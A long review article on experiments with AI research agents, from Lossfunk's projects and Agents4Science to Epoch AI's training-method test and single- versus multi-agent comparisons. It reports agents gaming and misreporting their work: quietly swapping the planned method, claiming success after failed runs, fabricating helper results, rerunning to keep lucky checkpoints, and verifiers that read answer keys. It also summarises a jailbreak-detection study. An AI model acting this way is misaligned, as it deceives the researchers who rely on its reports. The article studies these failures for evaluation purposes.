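Another project tried to train a world model together with a tree search. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings will change so that an agent can plan ahead, and a tree search compares possible sequences of moves. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the cloud service's time limit cut it off. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with a standard method called actor-critic, which removed what the experiment was meant to test. The task, a simple grid game, was also too easy to show a difference between the new program and the baseline, because both avoided nearly every accident.

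The third failed proposal was to train a world model on what a vision-language model extracts from an image instead of on the pixels. The plan called for training on fixed recordings, but the baseline, Dreamer, has to learn by interacting with its environment. Claude Code rebuilt Dreamer but mistakenly gave it rewards of zero, so the part that evaluates actions had nothing to learn from. Another line of code blocked the new training signal from reaching the world model. The rebuilt baseline performed 95% below Dreamer's established level.

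The evaluation agent caught the main problems in both world-model projects. It reported that the first no longer used the planned tree search, and it rated the second "Low" for how faithfully the code followed the plan. This is decent evidence for having a separate evaluator compare the code with the plan, although this one found the problems only after the agents had done the work.

### The project that succeeded

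The successful project was about jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The agents' idea was that such a prompt sets a model's safety training against its habit of following instructions, so that its answers should vary when someone asks repeatedly. Semantic entropy measures this variation. A program collects several answers, groups those with similar meanings, and calculates

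$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Five refusals form a single group, so $H = 0$. Two refusals, two sets of instructions and one evasive reply give $H \approx 1.05$, which would raise the alarm.

The method missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts. The revision agent then changed the question from whether the method works to why it doesn't. In 73–97% of the misses, the model refused every time in nearly the same words, and the detector did not flag the prompt because the responses were so similar. This is a sensible finding, but it makes the detector look worse than it might be in practice. Many of those misses would do no harm, because a model that refuses every time has resisted the attack.

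Three LLM reviewers gave the paper 4, 6 and 4 on a six-point scale, and a human reviewer gave it 4, a borderline accept. The LLM reviewer that gave it a 6 found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer thought the work was technically sound but noted that it compared the method mostly with simple baselines. The paper reported a negative result, as did The AI Scientist's workshop paper.

One success in four attempts is weak evidence of how often such a system works. Trehan and Chopra picked the jailbreak idea because it looked feasible, after seeing more ambitious ones fail. It required collecting and analysing answers from existing models, with no complicated training. By then they had also improved the system, for example by having it prepare several hypotheses instead of one.

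### Six kinds of failure

Trehan and Chopra sort the problems into six kinds:

1. Bias towards training data. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for the cloud service, although its instructions contained the current one.
2. Implementation drift. When a method is hard to run, the agent switches to an easier one, as it did with the tree search.
3. Loss of memory and context. The coding agent made up new training settings instead of looking up the ones in the plan.
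4. Overexcitement. Claude Code described its work as "the first ever paper" in a field, and agents reported success after experiments that had clearly failed.
5. Weak knowledge of the field. For a task that required continuous movements, the agents chose a baseline that could handle only separate choices.
6. Weak scientific taste. The agents ran the tree-search experiment from only one random starting point, so they couldn't tell a real effect from luck.

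The last two are hard to tell apart, and Trehan and Chopra did not count how often any of the six occurred. They suspect that overexcitement comes from training models to please users. They also found that the evaluation agent tended to read the coding agent's summary instead of the raw logs, which is a more immediate cause. A summary that leaves out a failure will mislead even a careful evaluator. They advise having evaluators work from the raw output, and the Carnegie Mellon audit supports this advice.

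### Where people stepped in

The revision agent was supposed to decide what to do after a failure, but it rarely did, because people ended most of the failed experiments themselves. They also gave Claude Code extra instructions while it was programming. In the jailbreak project, people, not the agents, noticed that some output was degenerate and some results were not statistically significant. They then edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, one to improve the flow and one to tone down the claims.

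Even so, on the conference's disclosure form they rated the experimental design, execution and writing as at least 95% AI. That may be a fair measure of who produced the text and code, but it is a poor measure of who made the important decisions, because a person can save a whole paper by pointing out in one sentence that an output is meaningless.

### A conference for AI authors

The Agents4Science conference took place online on 22 October 2025. James Zou, who co-created the Virtual Lab, was one of the organisers. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and people could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete. Three LLM reviewers scored each complete submission. Human experts, who did not see the LLM reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers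 that averaged at least 4 out of 6. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used specialised research agents. Most used general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, so the conference is better evidence about AI-written research in general than about simulated labs.

Authors reported how much of each stage the AI had done. It had done at least 95% of every stage in 23.3% of submissions, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved more human guidance. The evidence is thin, because only about seven of the 48 accepted papers met this threshold and about eleven would have matched the share among submissions. A gap of four papers could easily be chance. The AI had done at least half of every stage in almost equal shares of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

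The three LLM reviewers used the same instructions but had very different standards:

| LLM reviewer | Average score for all papers (of 6) | Average distance from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper showed only the good results. The LLM reviewers were more useful for finding contradictions within a paper. In one case, a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate program searched the web for every reference and found no match for one or more of them in about 56% of submissions.

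According to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler found the papers she reviewed technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She also warned that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork, was more positive. She had described the kinds of problems her company deals with to ChatGPT, which suggested the idea for her team's study of job markets, one of the conference's three top papers.

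### Two questions that experts had already answered

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so it couldn't find the answer online or remember it from training. Researchers who had written the submissions, and had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues chose these judges because a reviewer with a few hours and no special knowledge of the question may miss a paper's main weakness. Conference decisions are also partly luck, as NeurIPS's experiment with two sets of reviewers showed.

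The questions were both quite open:

- Can researchers measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set in training?
- Can a program detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data, without knowing the correct answers?

Each run had one main agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general agent program. The main agent could start helper agents for particular jobs, including a reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, but there was no fixed team of professor, student and engineer agents. The budget was $3,000 for the model, plus money for graphics processors. The time limit was six days, including a 24-hour extension.

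David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, a strong reject. The highest mark on any part of the review form was 3 out of 4, for the personality paper's originality.

### The engineering worked

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help with the research itself. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. In the TabPFN run, when four rented machines kept crashing, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't solve.

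This is a clear advance on Lossfunk's projects, where a time limit alone made Claude Code abandon the method. Stronger models probably explain much of the difference, though the larger budget and different tasks could also have contributed.

The agents also reported their work more accurately. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive claim. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught the problem each time. Checking by an agent with access to the evidence seems to have prevented the kind of fabricated result that was common in AgentRxiv.

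### The judgement didn't

Both reviewers liked the agents' early ideas, which resembled the reviewers' own first approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulties. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of artificial changes to the data. It then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that looking inside the model does not improve a detector.

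Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", since six failed attempts can't show that every possible attempt would fail. In his own experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent was probably right about those six. But a negative result is weak evidence if the attempt was poor. Lossfunk's jailbreak paper could support its more modest conclusion because it tested one method and explained why that method failed.

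The personality agent's evidence had a different problem. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing like a personality has changed. Africa called the measure "weak and potentially circular". He also objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand and that the results did not extend to a set of ten.

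The agents' own reviewer raised many of the same objections. It said of the TabPFN paper that six hand-designed statistics could not establish that there was no advantage, and it never recommended accepting either paper. The main agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. They had the means to do so, since both runs left more than half of the model budget unspent. Adding a critic therefore helps only if the agent in charge can tell a fatal objection from a minor one and is prepared to throw away its work. (The reviewer may not have been very discerning either. It saw only bad papers, so these results can't show whether it would have recognised a good one.)

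Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, which also divided the work among several agents. This run did use a real dataset in which conditions had changed. But the agents spent their $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the chosen method properly. This run also ended with a negative result.

### How much the two rejections prove

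The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa noted privately that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests he was comparing the two. Still, most of the objections concern faults any specialist could check, such as circular measurements and conclusions that don't follow.

The lack of a human comparison is a bigger gap. The original authors had months, and nobody gave a team of researchers six days and the same budget. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped, because the agents didn't use the time they had. That is convincing for these agents, but it doesn't show how a good PhD student would have done under the same limits. The set-up also required a paper, so agents had to write one even if their results were bad.

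The lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that agents are already useful where success is easy to measure, such as in making existing systems more efficient. But they argue that progress on such tasks won't be enough for AI to automate research as a whole.

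Part of the evidence Kirgis and colleagues cite is already out of date. They point to a board game at which models, including Opus 4.8, did not improve even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improve substantially over ten games. This weakens the case that models in general can't learn from their failures, though it doesn't show that the newer models have better research judgement. Dependable work also remains a problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

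### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI also ran a research test with a measurable goal, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each worked as an agent with 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and the test did not set up a team with assigned roles.

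The result is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35%. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from an unrelated trick. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Fable 5 may have been at a disadvantage. Kirgis and colleagues avoided it because, by their account, Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

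Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result, so chance variation could pass for improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. Copies of the Automated Alignment Researcher had done much the same when they shared only their best outcomes.

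The agents in the Princeton-led test were more honest, possibly because their task was different. An agent that has to beat a set score can gain by repeating runs and reporting a lucky one, while an agent that has to write a paper can report that its idea failed. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same model both kinds of task.

Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

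So the agents struggle with more than coming up with ideas, and engineering is harder to separate from judgement than the two rejected papers suggest. Getting a delicate training method to work takes many failed runs, and after each one the researcher has to decide whether the idea or the code is wrong. Fable 5.1 drew the wrong conclusion from its failures even though its method was known to work.

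## One agent or a team: controlled comparisons

Zou and Pak claim that agents with different roles do better than one agent. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Epoch AI compared a team with a single agent, so the claim needs other evidence. A fair test would give the same model the same task and budget twice, once as a team and once as a single agent. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, although it proved hard to keep all other conditions equal.

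### Why a team might do better

A single agent that works for days accumulates plans, code, error messages and abandoned ideas. Language models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text. Dividing the work among several agents gives each one less to read. An engineer agent, for example, doesn't need to read every abstract the literature search found.

Several agents can also search in parallel. A single agent tends to keep adjusting its latest idea, while three agents may start from three different ideas. They finish sooner if there are enough processors for all of them.

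A team also lets an agent that didn't write the code check it. This fresh agent doesn't have in its context the reasoning that led the programmer agent to its mistake. Separate checkers caught real faults in Lossfunk's projects and in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, although the faults in that test were caused by the team's own helper agents.

### Why it might do worse

Every hand-off can lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Let $C$ be everything a single agent has read and worked out, $M$ the messages that a team would pass on instead, and $Y$ the right answer. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because the agents write their messages from $C$,

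$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

A single agent with access to $C$ could write the same messages $M$ and answer using only those. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than a team's if the team sees only $M$.

This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of $C$. If the model loses track of a long context, a short, accurate summary may serve it better, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team can then match or beat the single agent. The argument also assumes that the team and the single agent have the same evidence. Research agents run experiments, so a team that chooses better experiments could learn more than a single agent.

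Conversation also uses tokens, and agents that have read the same material, like Agent Laboratory's postdoc and PhD student, have no new facts to exchange. Their conversation may still help by making the model reason for longer, but a single agent could also reason for longer.

Discussion can even turn right answers into wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, models a group in which each round of talk corrects a wrong agent with probability $a$ and misleads a right one with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents starts out right, the next round lowers accuracy whenever

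$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose a round corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones. The threshold is then two thirds of agents being right, so a group that starts with 50% right improves, and one that starts with 80% right gets worse.

Finally, agents that run on the same model may miss the same errors. Suppose a programmer agent makes a certain error in 20% of its programs. If an independent checker misses the error in a fifth of those programs, 4% of all programs still contain it after checking. If the checker misses the error for the same reason that the programmer made it, the share stays close to 20%.

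### What counts as an equal budget

A team of five agents that each respond once per round for two rounds calls the model ten times. Comparing that team with one agent that answers once can't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of the extra calls.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison should record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate attempts, and the use of outside tools. Holding all six equal is rarely possible, so he proposes a rule that depends on the conclusion being drawn. Researchers can conclude that a team beats a single-agent method only if the single-agent method had at least as much of the chosen resources as the team, and that teamwork brought no gain only if the single-agent method had no more than the team.

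Whether a team appears to outperform a single model depends heavily on the baseline. In experiments by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time on average, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time. Debate therefore lowered accuracy compared with voting alone. Across the studies Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, the team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a baseline with several attempts. In 53 of them, the team did not beat that baseline.

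These were mostly question-answering tests. In machine-learning research, GPU time is often the scarce resource, and a comparison can give both sides equal GPU time while one uses many more tokens.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, has become the usual single-agent baseline. It gives a coding agent one file, a short program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the file, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent repeats this until someone stops it.

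The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text that it did not train on:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total prediction loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes of text}}$$

Lower scores are better. The loop covers only the experimental stage of a simulated lab, with no literature review or paper. It is well suited to controlled comparisons because ordinary code computes the score and every experiment has the same training time.

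### Three generalists or three specialists

In March 2026, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, adapted Karpathy's task to a smaller graphics card and compared three ways of organising the agents:

- A single agent proposes one change per round.
- In the subagent design, three workers each propose a change without seeing the others' proposals, and the system tests them all. If more than one succeeds, a coordinator tries to merge them. The system accepts the merged version only if it beats the best individual one.
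- In the team design, an architecture expert, an optimiser expert and an efficiency expert take turns editing the same program, six turns in all, and pass on their reasons. The system trains the model only after the last turn. If the program crashes, an engineer agent tries to repair it.

All the workers and experts ran on GLM-4.6V, while the coordinator and engineer ran on GLM-4.7. Every set-up had a shared record of what had worked or failed, and the same check for obvious programming errors before training.

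With five minutes per training run, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists found three. The single agent made some early progress and then stalled. The subagents' changes were repetitive, though, with many rounds spent shrinking one part of the network from four times its basic width to 0.75 times. The specialists made more varied changes. One of their successful proposals altered the attention pattern, the learning schedule and the size of an embedding table at once.

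The specialists' code was also more fragile, because each specialist could break what an earlier one had written. Shen and colleagues conclude that subagents suit broad, shallow searches under tight time limits, and specialist teams suit deeper changes when there is more time.

The budgets were not equal enough to support this conclusion. Shen and colleagues fixed the length of each training run but not the total training time. The subagents could use three runs per round, or four with a merged version, while the single agent had one. Over 50 rounds, that allows at least 12.5 hours of training for the subagents and about four for the single agent. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the subagents' lead over the single agent therefore doesn't show that the design helped, because a single agent with 150 rounds might have done as well. The specialists also normally had one run per round, so they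 may have found about as many improvements per run as the subagents did.

The evidence for deeper changes is even weaker. It consists of examples of what the specialists changed, and a more complicated change isn't necessarily better. The longer ten-minute runs also produced combined changes, but Shen and colleagues do not show that the specialists overtook the subagents in those runs.

The single agent's proposals failed more often than the subagents' did. Differences in organisation don't easily explain this, because each subagent was the same model doing nearly the same job. Random variation between searches may be large enough to explain it. If so, it could also explain much of the gap between seven improvements and three.

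### AutoScientists forms teams around hypotheses

AutoScientists, a system that a Harvard group first described in May 2026, has neither a professor nor a fixed set of specialists. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, normally use nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three are analysts, who propose experiments, and six are experiment agents, who run them. The work goes like this:

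1. The agents read the task and the best program so far, post possible research directions on a forum, and criticise one another's ideas.
2. Once a majority votes to end the discussion, one analyst writes down the teams, each with its own direction.
3. The analysts look for settings that nobody has varied and rank directions by how much earlier changes mattered. Each adds two proposals at a time to the team's queue. At least one must be bold, or the analyst must explain publicly why no bold option exists.
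4. An experiment agent takes a proposal, edits the best program, trains the model and records the result. Failures go into a list of dead ends that every team can read.
5. When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or dissolve teams.

The system also guards against lucky results. If $\Delta$ is the improvement and $\sigma$ is the typical difference that random starting points cause, then

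$$
\text{decision} =
\begin{cases}
\text{accept} & \text{if } \Delta > 2\sigma \\
\text{repeat with a new starting point} & \text{if } 0 < \Delta \le 2\sigma \\
\text{reject} & \text{if } \Delta \le 0
\end{cases}
$$

A program that is run twice must improve the score both times. Epoch AI's agents instead reran their training and kept the best result.

### How much better than one agent?

On Karpathy's task, the answer depends on where the search starts. These are the best scores in bits per byte:

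| Comparison | Single agent | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|
| From the original program, 50 experiments | 0.9790 | 0.9777 |
| From the original program, longer runs | 0.9773 (83 experiments) | 0.9777 (71 experiments) |
| From AutoScientists' best program, about 100 experiments | No improvement on 0.9777 | 0.9730 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that AutoScientists came close to 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. The final scores are much less impressive. Random starting points alone shift a score by about 0.0007, so the 0.0013 gap after 50 experiments could be noise. Two repeats of the AutoScientists run ended at 0.9795 and 0.9780, the first worse than the single agent's 0.9790. With enough experiments, the single agent caught up.

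The last row is better evidence for the team. Both systems started from a program that was already good and received the same list of dead ends. AutoScientists recorded seven improvements, one of which was only a remeasurement of the starting program, and its total gain is several times the noise. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. It never proposed the team's first helpful change, which concerned the order of two operations in the attention mechanism.

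The comparison on a protein task is the most convincing because Gao and colleagues ran each system three times. The agents had to improve Kermut, an existing program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. The score measures how closely the predicted ranking of mutations matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. The AutoScientists team averaged 0.838 and the single agent 0.809, and the worst team run beat the best single-agent run. In all three of its runs, the team found a way to rescale the measurements that the single agent never found. The best team method also raised the average score on a set of 217 protein tests from 0.657 to 0.700, so it wasn't tailored to one protein.

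AutoScientists outranked an average of 74.4% of leaderboard entries across 24 biomedical tasks, compared with 66.1% for the single agent. Most of the gain came from drug discovery, and the two systems tied on protein engineering. Most of the tasks were run only once.

In all these tests, both sides had the same amount of computing for experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens. The results therefore show that more thought before each experiment can help, but not that it has to come from several agents. A single agent with the extra tokens could draft five proposals, criticise each one and run the best.

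### Taking the team apart

Gao and colleagues also removed one part of AutoScientists at a time, which nobody had done for Agent Laboratory. Higher scores are better in the first three rows of this table, and lower scores in the last.

| Task | Full system | No analysts | No comments between agents | Fixed teams | No sharing at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's effect on a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
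| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Binding of drugs to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full system has the best result in every row, but some of the gaps are unreliable. Its three runs on the heart-channel task averaged 0.853, the same score the agents got there without any sharing. The blood-protein test contains only 34 molecules, so a few predictions can change the result considerably.

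The language-model results are clearer, and they do not favour teams in general. After 50 experiments, the single agent, which remembered what it had tried, scored 0.9790, better than every incomplete team. When the agents shared nothing, five of six made the same first discovery within their first two experiments, which used up much of the joint budget.

Gao and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to reorganising teams during the run. The full system scored 0.9777, while a version that kept the same initial teams throughout scored 0.9794. But one repeat of the full system scored 0.9795, so the difference may be due to chance.

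More agents didn't reliably help either. On the language-model task, one analyst and one experiment agent matched the full team of nine, and a team of 14 did worse. On a version of the protein task without Kermut as a starting point, two agents scored 0.874, nine scored 0.670 and 14 scored 0.506. Nine did best only on the heart-channel task. Lange and colleagues likewise found that four workers in The Agentic Scientist did no better than two. So separating planning from running experiments may be useful, but it doesn't require many agents.

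Extra processors reliably speed up experiments. AutoScientists took 9.7 minutes per experiment with one graphics processor and 4.4 minutes with four.

### A less tidy problem

Karpathy's task has one file and fixed data. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) tests both kinds of system on a problem from Nokia's telephone networks. Given an engineer's fault report, a program has to find a document about the same incident or its solution among hundreds of thousands of records. The agents could change how the program represents documents, creates training examples and trains the search model. The score is the share of reports for which the first result is correct.

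The September 2026 study covers eight research campaigns. In the "informed" ones, the agents received a description of the techniques in Nokia's best human-designed system.

| Set-up | Coding agent | Informed? | Experiments | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Cursor | No | 33 | 27.4% |
| Single | Cursor | Yes | 17 | 34.3% |
| Single | Claude | No | 9 | 33.8% |
| Single | GPT-OSS | No | 12 | 33.5% |
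| Single | GPT-OSS | Yes | 13 | 32.4% |
| Team | GPT-OSS | No | 4 | 20.4% |
| Team | Cursor | No | 132 | 26.5% |
| Team | Claude | Yes | 18 | 24.0% |

Min and colleagues expected the teams to do better. They conclude that the number of agents made no substantial difference, but in their table every single-agent campaign beat every team. This is probably mostly because the single agents started with a search model called MPNet and the teams with another called MiniLM, and both rarely switched. Testing whether teams are worse would require campaigns that start from the same model.

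Min and colleagues also designed their teams differently from the one at Harvard. They used a central coordinator and assigned the three search areas themselves, so their teams resembled the fixed teams that did poorly in the Harvard test. GPT-OSS started its helper agents only once in dozens of attempts.

Nokia's best system scored 38.0% by combining several models, generating extra training data and re-ranking the results. No agent tried any of these methods, even when its instructions described them. Discussion among agents rarely led to anything beyond changes in settings. A team of agents that share a narrow idea of what to try next will mostly explore the same few options faster than one agent would.

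### When coordination helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), including Agent Laboratory's lead developer, Samuel Schmidgall, ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from 2025. The structures were a single agent and four types of team: independent agents whose answers a program simply joined together, agents under a coordinator, agents that talked directly to one another, and a mixture of the last two.

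| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs, including training models | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
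| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split into parallel tasks. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent could make a wall with three commands, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, which only added messages.

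Three of the six benchmarks resemble parts of a research project, though none is a whole one. Terminal-Bench includes machine-learning jobs, SWE-bench resembles debugging an experiment, and BrowseComp-Plus resembles a literature search. On all three, teams did little better than single agents, or did worse. Small differences on the first two are not meaningful because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

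Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the discussion model above, in which a group that is already mostly right has more to lose. But the rule is rough, as their full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success on combinations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that uses only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so their measurements of coordination add almost no explanatory power.

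They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator, but these figures are estimates of extra work, based on token use. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agent the same maximum number of steps. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that they describe no enforced limit on tokens for each task, and they estimate that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The extra tokens may explain part of the teams' gain in finance. The teams' losses elsewhere are more convincing because they occurred despite the teams using more tokens.

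### Do the job titles matter?

Kim and colleagues varied only the structure, meaning who talks to whom and who decides. The telecom study varied both the structure and each group's search area. Shen and colleagues changed job titles and structure together, so we can't tell from their results whether an "architecture expert" does better than a plain worker in the same position. Gao and colleagues removed the analyst role, but that also removed three agents and changed who was responsible for planning.

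Tran and Kiela come somewhat closer to testing the effect of named roles, though on questions that require combining several facts. In April 2026 they split a fixed number of reasoning tokens among two Solvers, a Fact Extractor and a Skeptic. With 500 tokens, this team averaged 36.5% across four models and two sets of questions. A single agent with all 500 tokens averaged 39.0%, and a group of workers without named roles averaged 31.0%. The roles may therefore have helped, but the two groups also combined their answers differently. With more tokens, the single agent still matched or beat every team. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, which left the models almost no room to reason.

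Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by rerunning the relay by Shen and colleagues with the same six turns, model and training time, but calling all three experts "researcher". If the scores stayed the same, the benefit of a specialist team would come from the repeated editing, and the specialist titles would be unnecessary.

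## Hundreds of agents publishing together: A Society of AI Scientists and Station

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a study from 19 November 2026, used 936 agents, compared with 14 in the largest team that Gao and colleagues tested. Samuel Schmidgall, first author of the Agent Laboratory and AgentRxiv papers, led the study with Rehaan Ahmad. Both work at alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing papers. Station, which dates from November 2025, has only six agents at a time, but they also publish papers and write to one another.

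### What people supplied

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study that began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. Human operators supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were meant to leave all the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

The agents worked for twelve weeks, from mid-August to November, and posted 936 studies to a shared server, much as copies of Agent Laboratory did with AgentRxiv. Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Hebrew-language article *936 AI agents ran their own scientific community for three months* that topics ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research. Most experiments trained or examined open-weight language models (ones anyone can download) with at most 14 billion parameters. Repeating the experiments therefore takes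 little computing power, but some of the findings may not hold for larger models.

The agents also set up 229 chat rooms and exchanged about 9,500 messages, according to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). That is only about ten messages per agent in twelve weeks, so the agents probably learned from one another mostly through papers and files.

### What the ledger can catch

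Every study came with code, raw data and a record linking each number in the paper to the output file it came from. Together, these records cover 1.92 million numbers, or about 2,000 per study. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

A ledger makes it easy to find numbers that no run produced, such as those in some AgentRxiv reports. It helps much less when the output itself is wrong, because it traces numbers back only to the output file. When AgentRxiv's programs printed random numbers as their accuracy, a ledger would have correctly linked those numbers to the output files.

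The agents corrected some mistakes without outside pressure. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 posted a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before publishing. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Equal credit also gives agents less reason to repeat runs and keep the luckiest one, as Epoch AI's agents did.

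### The Journal of Agent Research

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as its editor. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each, before the credit for the referee panel ran out and the reviews stopped.

While the panel was down, the editor read the code of three submissions in the queue. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each, as Maier recounts:

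- One program's verifier looked up the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

All three programs would have run without errors and saved real output files, so the ledger could have been in perfect order.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Removing the leak lowered the submission's accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

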